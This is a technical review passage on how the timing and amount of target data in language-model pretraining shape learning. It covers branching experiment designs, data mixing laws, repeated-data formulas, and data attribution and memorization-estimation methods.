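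A model isn't fully trained until its learning rate has come down, so each branch needs a final stretch of training with a falling rate before it can be tested fairly. Fabre and colleagues used 30,000 steps for this at each of eight checkpoints, or 240,000 steps in total, compared with 600,000 for the main run. When they finished the 2021 checkpoint on text from 2024, it scored 73.2% on general benchmarks, rather than the 71.7% it scored when finished on text from 2021. Every branch should therefore finish on the same ordinary data. Averaging checkpoints instead, as Luo and colleagues did, takes less compute. A researcher who cares only about the model after fine-tuning may be able to skip the final stretch, since Yano and colleagues found that models without it did well after fine-tuning.

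If the main run has to use cosine decay, the researcher can **pause its schedule** and give the block the same short schedule at every position, as Shinnick and colleagues did with their puzzles. The learning rate is then the same for every block, but the ordinary training afterwards still differs. An early block is followed by training at a high learning rate, which overwrites what the model learned from the block faster. A late block can also damage skills the model already has, as the last puzzle block did. Because developers don't normally train this way, the result may not carry over to an ordinary run.

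Recency is strongest when the learning rate is constant, so the researcher should also **give every branch the same ordinary training after the block**, with the same number of tokens from the same mixture at the same learning rate. With 20 billion tokens after each block, the three branches end at 42, 72 and 102 billion tokens, plus a final stretch of perhaps 5 billion. Because their total lengths differ, the researcher has to compare each branch with the ordinary model at the same length, after the same final stretch.

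This design takes 198 billion tokens, whereas four complete runs from scratch would take 428 billion. The ordinary run takes 102 billion, its three final stretches take 15 billion in total, and the three branches take 27 billion each.

In this example, the researcher could also extend the earliest and latest branches until each has trained on 80 billion ordinary tokens after the block. With the tests after 20 billion tokens, this gives four results that vary the stage of exposure and the time since exposure separately. If the two branches match at both times, stage makes no difference. If they match after 20 billion tokens but not after 80 billion, the effect of exposure at one stage lasts longer.

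The extension adds about 195 billion tokens, because the ordinary run has to continue as well, and roughly doubles the compute. It also needs a constant learning rate, since a longer cosine schedule would change the rate during the block. The length constraint would still make a steady decline in sensitivity hard to identify.

Finally, the researcher should **test at several checkpoints and after a standard fine-tune**. A test right after the block shows how much the model learned, and later tests show how much it kept. A single test at the end can miss differences in both when they offset each other. This nearly happened in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, where early documents had larger effects that also faded more.

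Each test may need its own final stretch of training. Fine-tuning can also reteach the behavior. In the experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues, models appeared to have forgotten less of their first language, English, on tasks that involved fine-tuning in English than on a grammar test that didn't. The standard fine-tune should therefore exclude examples of the behavior being tested. Measuring the model's loss on the target text also helps, because a model can stop showing a behavior while it still retains traces of the data. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, models still gave a raised probability to statements of facts that they could no longer use to answer questions.

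### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the results to expect if only one explanation is true. In practice, several may be true at once, and their effects may partly cancel out. All the comparisons use equal amounts of target data in blocks of equal length, and each effect is the difference from an ordinary model trained for the same total length. The last two explanations both predict a larger effect from early data, but they differ in whether a late block has less effect from the start or an early block's effect grows over time.

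| Explanation | Constant rate, all runs end at the same point | Constant rate, equal training after each block | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | later blocks have larger effects | no difference | effects shrink as ordinary training continues |
| Learning rate | no difference | no difference | the best position moves when the learning-rate schedule changes |
| Sensitive period | largest effect at one stage | largest effect at the same stage | the peak stays at that stage when runs are longer |
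| Early data limits later learning | earlier blocks have larger effects | earlier blocks have larger effects | late blocks have less effect even right after exposure, and the gap depends on what the earlier data was |
| Later training builds on the target data | earlier blocks have larger effects | no difference | effects grow as ordinary training continues |

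## Predicting the effect of amount alone with data mixing laws

An equal-amount comparison needs a reference run for every total studied. Ten start times give ten different totals, and training a reference run for each takes a lot of compute. A researcher can instead train a few *uniform runs*, in which the share of target data stays constant, and use them to predict the results of the rest. The prediction comes from a *data mixing law*, a fitted formula that gives the model's loss from the share of each kind of data in a run.

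### The exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with only two kinds of data, computer code and web pages. They trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters for 30 billion tokens on five mixtures, from 25% to 75% code. After they subtracted a constant from each loss, the logarithm of what remained formed a straight line when plotted against the share. For M kinds of data, this becomes

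Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(tᵢ₁p₁ + tᵢ₂p₂ + … + tᵢ_M p_M)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on held-out text of kind i, and pⱼ is the share of the training data that is of kind j. The constant cᵢ is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, kᵢ scales the rest of the loss, and tᵢⱼ describes how strongly data of kind j affects the loss on kind i.

To test the formula, Ye and colleagues added books as a third kind of data, fitted the law to 24 mixtures and predicted the losses for eight others. The average error was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Guessing the middle of the observed range every time would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10.

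With only target data and ordinary data, the law is simpler. If p is the share of target data, the share of ordinary data is 1 − p, and the exponent is

t₁p + t₂(1 − p) = t₂ + (t₁ − t₂)p

The constant t₂ can be absorbed into k, which leaves

L = c + k exp(tp), where t = t₁ − t₂

The coefficient t measures the effect of exchanging ordinary data for target data. With more kinds of data, the coefficients are still only relative, because the shares always sum to one. Adding the same number to every coefficient and rescaling k to match leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ye and colleagues read a negative coefficient as a sign that a kind of data helps, but the fit only determines whether it helps more than the others.

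Suppose three uniform runs of 100 billion tokens have target shares of 0%, 2% and 4%, and their losses on held-out target text are 2.70, 2.40 and 2.20 (invented figures). Under the exponential law, equal steps in share multiply the removable part of the loss by the same factor, so

(2.40 − c)² = (2.70 − c)(2.20 − c)

This gives c = 1.80 and k = 0.90. Each extra 2 percentage points of target data removes a third of the loss above 1.80, which makes t about −20. For a share of 1.6%, the law predicts a loss of 2.45.

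Three runs are just enough to determine three unknowns, so none are left to check the fit. With so few runs, c is also very sensitive to error. If the middle run had come out at 2.41, c would be 1.65. The prediction for 1.6% would rise by only 0.01, but the prediction for 10% would fall by 0.06. A mixing law's predictions are much more reliable within the range of shares used to fit it than outside that range.

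### Adding model size and length

The coefficients above apply to one model size and one length of training. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, include both. With N parameters and D training tokens, their *additive law* is

L = E + 1/(C₁p₁^γ₁ + … + C_M p_M^γ_M) + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is a constant, the second term depends on the mixture, and the last two terms shrink as the model and the training run grow. The other letters are numbers to fit. Because only the second term depends on the mixture, the best mixture is the same at every scale. In the *joint law*, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change as models get larger.

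The law's accuracy depends heavily on what it is used to predict. The table gives the additive law's average error as a percentage of the measured loss, with the range across kinds of text.

| Prediction | Runs used for the fit | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| New mixtures, same model size and length | 25 mixtures, 200 million parameters, 8 billion tokens | 0.12% to 0.19% |
| New mixtures, same model size, several lengths | 25 mixtures, 200 million parameters | 0.15% to 0.26% |
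| Models with 3 billion parameters | models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters | 0.31% to 4.45% |

The joint law reduced the largest error for the 3-billion-parameter models to 2.51%, though it did worse than the additive law on five of the seven kinds of text. Shukor and colleagues found that 10 to 20 mixtures were enough for a good fit with three to eight kinds of data. But in their main experiments each kind made up at least about 10% of every mixture, so their coefficients provide little information about the effect of target data at a share of 1%. A researcher working with such small shares has to fit a new law to runs in that range.

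### The amount-only baseline

None of these formulas has an input for when the data appears. A researcher can enter only a run's total share, Q/D, which is the number of target tokens divided by the number of all training tokens. In the earlier example of four runs, A spreads 4 billion target tokens over all 100 billion, and C puts the same number in the last 40 billion. Both have a total share of 4%, so the law fitted above predicts a loss of 2.20 for both. It predicts 2.45 for B and D, which have 1.6 billion target tokens each.

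Shukor and colleagues assume that the mixture stays fixed throughout training, which is not true of run C. Their law's prediction is useful here for that reason, since it gives the loss to expect if only the amount matters. Entering the 10% share from run C's late stretch would be a mistake, because the law would then return 1.92, the loss of a model trained on 10 billion target tokens.

To use this baseline, a researcher first trains uniform runs with the same model size, length, learning-rate schedule and source of ordinary data as the runs of interest. The shares in these uniform runs should extend a little above and below the totals to be predicted. The researcher then measures the law's error on uniform runs it was not fitted to, for example by leaving out one run at a time, refitting the law and predicting the missing run. The error on the runs used for the fit is usually too small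 to serve as a standard. After measuring the error on the left-out runs, the researcher compares the reordered run with the law's prediction for it.

Suppose the predictions for ten uniform runs are off by at most 0.02, and run C's loss is 2.10 instead of the predicted 2.20. That gap is five times the largest error, so amount alone is a poor explanation. A gap of 0.03 would be much weaker evidence. Even if order made no difference, one additional run would have about a 1 in 11 chance of missing its prediction by more than the other ten did. Reducing that chance to 1 in 20 requires 19 uniform runs.

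The law can also convert the gap into an amount of data, as Kotha and Liang did with their reference schedule. A uniform run would need a target-data share of about 5.4% to reach a loss of 2.10, so placing the 4 billion target tokens late lowered the loss as much as adding about 1.4 billion target tokens to a uniform run would. This is easier to interpret than a 0.10 difference in loss, and a developer can compare it with the cost of collecting more data.

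A gap doesn't reveal whether recency, concentration, the learning rate or a sensitive period caused it, so the controls described earlier are still necessary.

The formula can also mispredict the effect of amount. With two kinds of data, the exponential law either only rises or only falls as the amount increases, so it can't fit a response that is best at an intermediate amount. If the response has a hump, as it may for Sam and colleagues' safety package, a researcher who fits a single exponential could mistake the hump for an effect of timing. Ye and colleagues allow for humps by adding several exponentials, some of which can fall while others rise. It helps to plot the uniform runs before choosing a formula.

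Fitting a law is rarely worthwhile for a single reordered run, because one uniform run with the same total makes the comparison directly. Uniform runs with different shares also can't branch from a common checkpoint, because their data differs from the first step onward. A law saves compute when an experiment includes many totals, or when a researcher wants to reanalyze published start-time experiments that lack matched runs.

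### Counting repeated data

The total share counts a repeated token as much as a new one. This is not a problem if the uniform and reordered runs train on the same unique target data the same number of times. If they don't, the researcher has to estimate how much repeated tokens contribute compared with new ones.

The standard formula comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. For U unique tokens and R passes, the *effective data* is

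U × [1 + H(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/H))]

They estimated H at about 15. At that value, four passes through a dataset are worth as much as one pass through 3.7 times as much fresh data. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through its data had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw fresh data throughout.

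This value of H may not suit a small set of target data. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the entire training set, whereas target data usually repeats within a stream of fresh text. By their formula, the repeated tokens in the first four passes are worth about 91% of fresh ones on average. Chai and Xiong's estimate for shorter runs was about half, so there is good reason to fit H again for each experiment. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which studies scarce target data within a larger mixture, reports that a formula that treats all tokens as interchangeable "fails completely".

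Effective data also never decreases with more passes, although too many can make a model worse on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that their formula greatly underestimates the loss of models that overfit, such as those trained for 44 passes.

The researchers who mixed music, chemistry and proofs into the pretraining of billion-parameter models fitted a law that allows for this. They split the loss on unseen target text into the loss on the target text used for training, which falls, and the gap between the two, which grows:

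L_test = (A T^(−a) + C) + G T^g

T is the number of pretraining tokens so far, and a and g are positive. C, G and both exponents depend on the share of target data. For example, with the invented values a = 0.3, g = 0.6, A = 2, C = 1 and G = 0.01, and T in billions, the loss on unseen text is 1.72 after 50 billion tokens, falls to a minimum of 1.65 at about 167 billion, and rises to 1.70 by 400 billion.

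They fitted the law to runs with up to 5% music and used it to forecast a run with 10%. It correctly predicted that this run would start to overfit at about 70 billion tokens, after about 23 passes through the 300 million tokens of music. To predict the loss after fine-tuning, they added another power law for the improvement from fine-tuning. Using runs of up to 120 billion tokens, they correctly forecast that training with 2% music would overtake training with 5% music at about 280 billion tokens.

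Overfitting can make a late start look better. If two runs of 200 billion tokens use 10% music, one from the start and the other from 130 billion tokens onward, the first makes 67 passes through the music and the second makes 23. If the late run has the lower loss, it may only have overfitted less. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula would not capture this. It puts the effective data at 15.8 times the unique music for the early run and 12.5 times for the late one, so it predicts a lower loss for the early run. The law with a rising term gives a fairer baseline for the late run, which is the predicted loss of a uniform run with 3.5% music over 200 billion tokens. However, its coefficients are specific to that 300-million-token dataset, and a smaller dataset would need a new fit.

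### Laws that include time

Perhaps the simplest way to put timing into a mixing law is to replace the total share with a weighted one:

p_w = (1/D) × [w(1)p(1) + w(2)p(2) + … + w(D)p(D)]

The weights w(t) average one. If they are all equal, p_w is the total share and the law is the ordinary one, just as a distributed lag model with equal weekly effects reduces to an effect of total exposure. Suppose instead that target data in the last 40% of training counts twice as much as earlier data. The weights are then 0.71 for the first 60% of training and 1.43 for the rest, run C's weighted share is 5.7%, and its predicted loss is 2.08 rather than 2.20. The update weights that Bergsma and colleagues calculated from the optimizer settings would be a reasonable first guess for w(t). Ye and colleagues leave a mixing law for changing proportions to future work, but several existing laws include parts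 of what it would need.

A data mixing law can be fitted to a single stage of training. Ye and colleagues took a partly trained 70-million-parameter model and continued training it for 10 billion tokens on four mixtures of its original data and Python code. The exponential law fitted the results and correctly predicted the share of code at which the loss on the original data would stay the same. A researcher could repeat this from an early and a late checkpoint, with the same data and learning rate. If the law's coefficient t differed between the two, the model's response to the target data would have changed. The comparison wouldn't show whether the change in loss lasts.

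In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly estimate the coefficients during a single run and adjust the mixture to match. In a test where they first had to learn the proportions on shorter runs, this consistently improved on existing methods. The result suggests that coefficients from a short run don't always suit a longer one, so it may be a mistake to treat a mixing law as fixed. But their method changes both the amount and the timing of each kind of data, so the improvement isn't evidence for the effect of either one alone.

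Forgetting laws describe what happens to earlier learning in a later stage. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. They predict the loss on the original pretraining data afterwards as

L_after = L_before + A F^β / ((1 + Bq)N)^α + E

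F is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and q is the share of pretraining data mixed into fine-tuning. For scientific papers, the constants are A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. With 30 million tokens of papers, the formula predicts a loss increase of about 0.68 for the smallest model. Mixing in 1% pretraining data cuts this to about 0.22. For the largest model, the predicted increase without mixing is about 0.11.

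The law's average error was 0.49%, and the error stayed below 1% when Bethune and colleagues fitted the law to smaller models and datasets and used it to predict results for larger ones. In a timing experiment, a law of this type could estimate how much later training reduces the effect of an early block, and so separate recency from a sensitive period. This would need new measurements, because Bethune and colleagues tracked the loss on general pretraining text, not on one small part of it. They also fine-tuned on at most 30 million unique tokens, whereas an early block of target data may be followed by tens of billions of tokens. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) notes that studies of continued pretraining report substantial forgetting in some settings and good retention in others, so one set of coefficients is unlikely to cover them all.

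The constant E shows how easily an effect of the learning rate can be mistaken for forgetting. Bethune and colleagues expected the loss to rise even if they fine-tuned only on pretraining data, because their fine-tuning learning rate was higher than the rate at the end of pretraining and undid some of the benefit of the final decay. About 0.06 of the increase in loss therefore has little to do with the new data.

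Other laws predict loss from the learning-rate schedule. Bethune and colleagues cite one by Tissue and colleagues (2024), and Shukor and colleagues cite a later one that predicts whole loss curves. Combined with a mixing law, such a law could estimate how much of a gap comes from the learning rate in use when the model trained on the target data. For uniform runs, the schedule seems to matter little. When Shukor and colleagues switched from a constant rate to cosine decay, the best share of each kind of data changed by at most 2 percentage points. This result can't be applied to reordered runs, where changing the schedule has reversed which order works best.

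### From loss to behavior

All these laws predict loss, and a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt changes. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 training runs. For a typical token, the loss stayed high, dropped within a short stretch of training and then leveled off. The average loss falls smoothly because these drops happen at different times for different tokens. Whether a model refuses a request may depend on the first few tokens of its answer, which hardly affect the average loss on a body of text. A small gap from the amount-only baseline could therefore come with a large change in refusals or no change at all.

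The choice of text for measuring loss also matters. Shukor and colleagues used their law to choose two training mixtures for models with 7 billion parameters. The first minimized the predicted average loss on the training sources, and the second minimized the predicted loss on a dataset used for alignment. The model trained on the second mixture scored 37% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the model trained on the first scored 32%.

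A researcher can apply the same procedure to the behavior itself by fitting a curve to the refusal rates of uniform runs, preferably in log-odds, and using it to predict the reordered run's refusal rate from its total share. The curve may need a different shape. If the behavior has a threshold share, as recall did in Gu and colleagues' biography experiment, an exponential fitted below the threshold would not predict the behavior above it. Refusal rates are also noisier than loss, so the error on held-out uniform runs will probably be larger.

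### When a change of scale looks like timing

A law fitted to small models may be too inaccurate to judge a single large run with reordered data. In the table above, the errors for some kinds of text were many times larger when the law had to predict bigger models. Early exposure to music, proofs and chemistry lowered the final loss by 0.8% to 2.0% in the experiments described earlier. An effect of that size would be visible with a prediction error of 0.2% but hidden by an error of 4%.

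The error can also be biased in one direction. Ye and colleagues fitted laws to models with up to 410 million parameters and 30 billion training tokens, then predicted the loss of billion-parameter models after 100 billion tokens. The predicted losses were lower than the measured ones, though the mixtures were still ranked correctly. If one of the large models had received its data in an unusual order, its higher-than-predicted loss would have made that order look harmful.

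The effect of a mixture can also change as models grow. Ye and colleagues ranked 20 mixtures by loss at several model sizes and found that at most 10 of them kept the same relative order at every size. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* attributes the effect of a mixture partly to competition between kinds of data for the model's limited capacity, and this competition may ease in a larger model. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), additive laws assume that the ranking of mixtures stays essentially the same at every scale.

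A single uniform run at the large scale reveals much of this error. Suppose the law predicts a loss of 2.20 for both a uniform and a reordered run, and they come out at 2.24 and 2.25. The reordered run is 0.05 worse than predicted, but 0.04 of that is error in the law, which leaves only 0.01 to explain. The uniform run should have nearly the same total share as the reordered one, because the law's error may vary with the mixture. If the totals are exactly equal, the researcher can compare the two runs directly, without the law.

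## Tracing effects to training steps with data attribution

A data mixing law describes whole runs, so it can't show which part of a run produced an effect. *Data attribution* methods estimate how a model's output would change if a researcher removed or added given training examples. For a study of timing, the useful quantity is how much the output would differ if the model had skipped an example at step s, with the rest of the run unchanged. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, call this the example's trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. Measuring it directly means retraining from step s for every example, so attribution methods estimate it from a single run.

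### The effect of a single exposure

Suppose the model trains by plain gradient descent and the batch at step s includes an example z. Skipping z leaves out one part of that step, so afterwards the parameters differ from those of the real run by

δ = ηₛ ∇ℓ(z, θₛ)

where ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on z. Every later step changes this difference. Moving the parameters by a small δ changes the gradient at step k by about H_k δ, where H_k is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The step subtracts η_k times the gradient, so it turns δ into

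δ − η_k H_k δ = (I − η_k H_k) δ

where I is the identity matrix. Repeating this for every step after s, and multiplying by the gradient of the measured behavior f at the end of training, gives the *unrolled formula*:

change in f ≈ ηₛ ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(z, θₛ)

If the loss is averaged over a batch of B examples, the right side must also be divided by B. With a single parameter, the product reduces to the shrinking factors of the one-parameter model described earlier.

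Timing affects the learning rate ηₛ, the example's gradient ∇ℓ(z, θₛ) and the product. These three terms correspond roughly to the explanations that the controls for learning rate and recency try to separate. In a sensitive period, the example's gradient would be unusually large, or would point in a direction that matters for the behavior and that later training preserves. Recency affects the product, which has more factors for an early example than for a late one.

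How much the product shrinks an effect depends on the direction. Where the loss curves sharply, with η times the curvature equal to 0.01, only 0.004% of the difference is left after 1,000 steps. Where the curvature is a hundred times smaller, 90% is left. Where the loss curves downward, the factor is above 1 and the effect grows, as it would if later training built on the target data.

The amount of target data determines the number of terms in the estimate. If the model trains on target examples at 1,000 points in the run, their estimated total effect is the sum of 1,000 such expressions. This has the same form as a distributed lag model, except that the researcher calculates the weights from the training run instead of fitting them to outcomes.

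### Why influence functions give one score per example

The classical attribution method, the *influence function*, estimates the effect of removing z from a dataset of N examples as

(1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

Every term here is evaluated at the final parameters θ*, and s doesn't appear. So two copies of a document, one in the first batch and one in the last, get the same score, as Wang and colleagues point out. That would be correct if training always ended at the same minimum of the loss, whatever the order of the data. Large language models don't train for long enough to reach a minimum, and may not have a unique one.

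The unrolled formula shows what happened to the position. Take one direction with curvature h, and assume that the learning rate η and the example's gradient g never change. Summing the effect over K possible positions gives

ηg [1 + (1 − ηh) + … + (1 − ηh)^(K−1)] = (g/h) [1 − (1 − ηh)^K]

For a long run this approaches g/h, the one-dimensional version of H⁻¹∇ℓ. So an influence function roughly averages over all the points in training where the example could have appeared. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) derive the same result for full networks in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*.

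### Methods that keep the position

The Hessian of a model with 410 million parameters has about 170 quadrillion entries, so nobody can compute the product in the unrolled formula by writing out the matrices. Existing methods approximate the product, avoid it, or compute its effect without storing a Hessian.

TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, leaves the product out. Each time the model trains on z, TracIn adds an estimate of how much that step lowered the loss on a test example z′:

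Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(z′, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

TracIn measures what the model learned at each exposure to an example but not how much of it lasted. Suppose an early example lowers the loss by 0.10, of which 0.02 survives to the end of training, and a late one lowers it by 0.05, all of which survives. TracIn gives the early example twice the score, although the late one lowers the finished model's loss more.

The practical version of TracIn is even less suited to measuring timing. It evaluates every example at the same few saved checkpoints, regardless of when the model saw it. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement in one sense, because the order of examples would be different in another run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected checkpoints may also make the estimates less accurate. The main test of TracIn was whether it could find mislabeled images. On a set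 of small photographs, it ranked more than 80% of the mislabeled images in the top fifth, compared with less than half for two other methods. Finding wrong labels is useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't test predictions about retraining.

Bae and colleagues simplify the product with SOURCE, a method that divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. SOURCE can distinguish an example in the first segment from one in the last, but it averages over positions within a segment, much as an influence function does over the whole run. It requires the compute of influence functions multiplied by the number of checkpoints, and they used six.

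SOURCE was tested by retraining models on 100 random halves of each dataset and checking how well the scores predicted the ranking of the results. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE did better than TracIn, influence functions and two other methods on every task, the largest of which used a language model with 120 million parameters. SOURCE also did well at estimating how the first stage of training affected the final model when image classifiers were trained on one dataset and then another. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example, partly because random differences between training runs can hide such a small effect.

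*Data value embedding*, the method in Wang and colleagues' paper, gives a separate score for every training step. During training, the program saves a compressed gradient for each example. It then works backwards from the last step, using products of these gradients in place of the Hessian. The calculation processed 668 examples a second on one GPU, compared with 42 for an efficient version of influence functions. The largest model had 410 million parameters, but Wang and colleagues compared the scores with retraining only on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. On that network, the scores correlated well with the measured effect of removing an example, whether from the last pass or from all passes. The method treats the optimizer as plain gradient descent, but language models normally use Adam or a variant of it.

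In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the approximations of older methods by calculating the derivative of the final result exactly. They go back through every training step, recomputing the model's state where necessary. In one test, they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and removed random 1% subsets of the training data. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses, while the older methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were less accurate when they removed 20% of the data.

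MAGIC calculates each example's contribution at each training step and adds these up into one score. A researcher interested in timing could save the separate contributions. The method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it has to be repeated for every quantity measured. But a model's average score on 500 prompts counts as one quantity, so a single calculation is enough for one behavior.

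MAGIC also requires training to be *smooth*, meaning that small changes to the data have predictable effects. Ordinary training often isn't smooth at first. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps and start the calculation from there, but this leaves out the data from those steps, which a study of early sensitivity would need.

*Stagewise attribution* estimates a model's sensitivity to training examples at a given checkpoint, not what an exposure contributes to the finished model. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) make many slightly altered copies of a checkpoint by training it with added noise, then record each copy's loss on many examples. If copies that do better on one example also do better on another, training on either should help with the other at that stage. Their largest model had 14 million parameters.

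| Method | What a score describes | Cost | Largest model tested | Comparison with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | immediate drop in loss at each exposure | gradients at a few checkpoints | 120 million parameters, by Bae and colleagues | less accurate than SOURCE |
| SOURCE | effect on the finished model, averaged within a segment | influence functions × number of checkpoints | 120 million | most accurate of five methods when using a single training run |
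| Data value embedding | effect of one step on the finished model | saved gradients plus a fast backward pass | 410 million | good, but only on a small digit classifier |
| MAGIC | exact first-order effect on the finished model | 3 to 5 training runs per quantity measured | 2 billion, fine-tuning only | correlation of 0.97 with 1% of data removed |
| Stagewise attribution | sensitivity at one checkpoint | about 800 small training steps per checkpoint | 14 million | agreed with timed changes in two very small models |

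### What the scores show about timing

Wang and colleagues applied data value embedding to a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. They scored each training example by its effect on the final loss on general text. Scores were high for examples from the very start of training, then fell and stayed low for a long stretch before rising gradually towards the end.

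They divided each score by the learning rate, which makes the curve useful for finding sensitive periods but misleading as a measure of what each batch contributed. The learning rate is close to zero when warm-up begins, so the scores overstate the first batches' contributions. The early peak doesn't necessarily contradict Bergsma and colleagues' finding that models retain early batches worst, because the two measures differ. A model can forget the particular text in an early batch and still benefit from the general patterns it learned there.

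The model may still have been sensitive to the target data during the low stretch. According to the mathematics of data value embedding, an example loses most of its influence when similar examples follow it, because they would have taught the model the same thing. If target data appears throughout training, early target examples can get low scores because later ones make them redundant. In a run where the target data stopped early, the same examples might score much higher.

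Wang and colleagues also tested whether the high-scoring periods matter in practice, using a method that chooses training examples whose gradients match those of general text. Using the method only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as using it throughout. Using it only at the start, for less than 4% of training, gave about half the full benefit. But the benefit may level off as the method runs for longer, so the fair comparison is with a run that uses it for the same number of steps in the middle of training.

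Lee and colleagues found that the effect of an example can reverse during training. In a small network that learned the features of eight living things, training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. If an example helps by 0.03 early on and hurts by 0.03 later, its total effect is zero, so a researcher who looks only at the total would miss both effects.

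They then varied when certain tokens received extra weight in training a language model with 3 million parameters. They measured the effect on *induction*, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". In each run, tokens in such patterns counted four times as much as usual during one 500-step window. All runs had the same starting parameters and the same data in the same order. Extra weight early in training delayed the skill or prevented it from forming properly, while extra weight at steps 4,000 to 4,500 or 5,000 to 5,500 made it appear sooner. The stagewise scores from an ordinary run had suggested that the later windows would have this effect.

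This is one of the more direct tests of a sensitive period in a language model, because the windows had the same length and the same extra weight. But it measured how soon a skill appeared, not whether the finished model had a lasting difference.

### Estimating memorization from the order of batches

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of timing without gradients or retraining. They used Pythia, a set of language models with public checkpoints and a known order of training data. They defined memorization as how much training on a passage changes the model's ability to predict it. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe how well the model would have predicted the passage without training on it.

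They estimated this with *difference-in-differences*, a method from economics. Let Y_c(g) be the average log-probability, at checkpoint c, of passages the model trained on at step g, and let Y_c(∞) be the average for passages it never trained on. Memorization is then

[Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

For example, suppose the average log-probability of the trained passages rises from −5,000 just before exposure to −4,900 at a later checkpoint, while the average for unseen passages rises from −5,010 to −4,930 over the same period. Then 80 points of the trained passages' 100-point gain reflect general improvement, and the other 20 reflect memorization.

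The estimate depends on two assumptions. *Parallel trends* means that if the model had not trained on the chosen passages, its performance on them would have improved as much, on average, as its performance on the unseen ones. This is reasonable for Pythia because its data was shuffled, but much less safe for a model whose developers saved the best data for last. *No anticipation* means that a passage has no effect before the model trains on it. That is true on the first pass through the data but not on the second, so the main analysis stops at the end of the first pass, at step 95,000 of 143,000.

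Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so Lesci and colleagues treated each 1,000 batches as one group. They sampled 100 passages from each group, added 2,000 unseen ones, and computed the log-probability of every passage at every checkpoint. They did this for models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

At the first checkpoint after exposure, memorization was stronger for passages seen early in training and declined as the learning rate fell. Memorization of a given passage then faded, leveling off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models memorized more and retained more, while the smallest retained nothing measurable. By the end of the first pass through the data, the most recent groups of passages were the best memorized, and for many earlier groups the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern in a 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in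 the largest model well. An earlier analysis of Pythia found that a passage's position in training made no difference to memorization. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistics.

Their explanation is that a high learning rate makes the model store more from each batch but also overwrite more of what it stored before. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, these two effects canceled out by the end of the run, when the learning rate fell to zero. At step 95,000, Pythia's learning rate was still at least about a quarter of its peak, which may be why recent passages had an advantage at that point.

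The Pythia analysis needed no new training and in effect compares equal amounts of data at 95 positions in training, since the model was trained on each passage once. But each position has a different combination of learning rate, earlier training and later training, so the results can't show whether the model was also more sensitive at some stage. Dividing the initial memorization by the learning rate would be a rough first check.

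The method is also harder to apply to safety behaviors than to memorization. A refusal in the training data matters because it changes how the model answers other requests. But if training on that refusal improves the model's predictions of refusals it wasn't trained on, difference-in-differences subtracts the improvement as part of the general trend, even though this is the effect the researcher wants to measure.

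### Where first-order estimates fail

Every method based on the unrolled formula predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their separate effects, so the estimate ignores interactions between exposures. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests after training on two similar sets of refusals, 58% if one set is removed, and 20% if both are removed. Removing one set has little effect because the other can replace it, so adding the two effects wrongly predicts 56% without both.

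The same problem affects estimates of amount. In the earlier invented example of a mixing law, the loss was 2.20 with 4% target data and 2.70 with none. The slope at 4% is about 0.08 per percentage point, so a first-order estimate predicts that removing all the target data would raise the loss by 0.32, but the true increase is 0.50. If a behavior appears only above a threshold share, the error could be far larger, because below the threshold each example has almost no effect by itself.

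MAGIC's high accuracy with 1% of the data removed is therefore only partly reassuring. The removed subsets were random, so the remaining examples were much like the missing ones. Removing all the target data leaves no examples of that kind, even if the target data is only 1% of the total.

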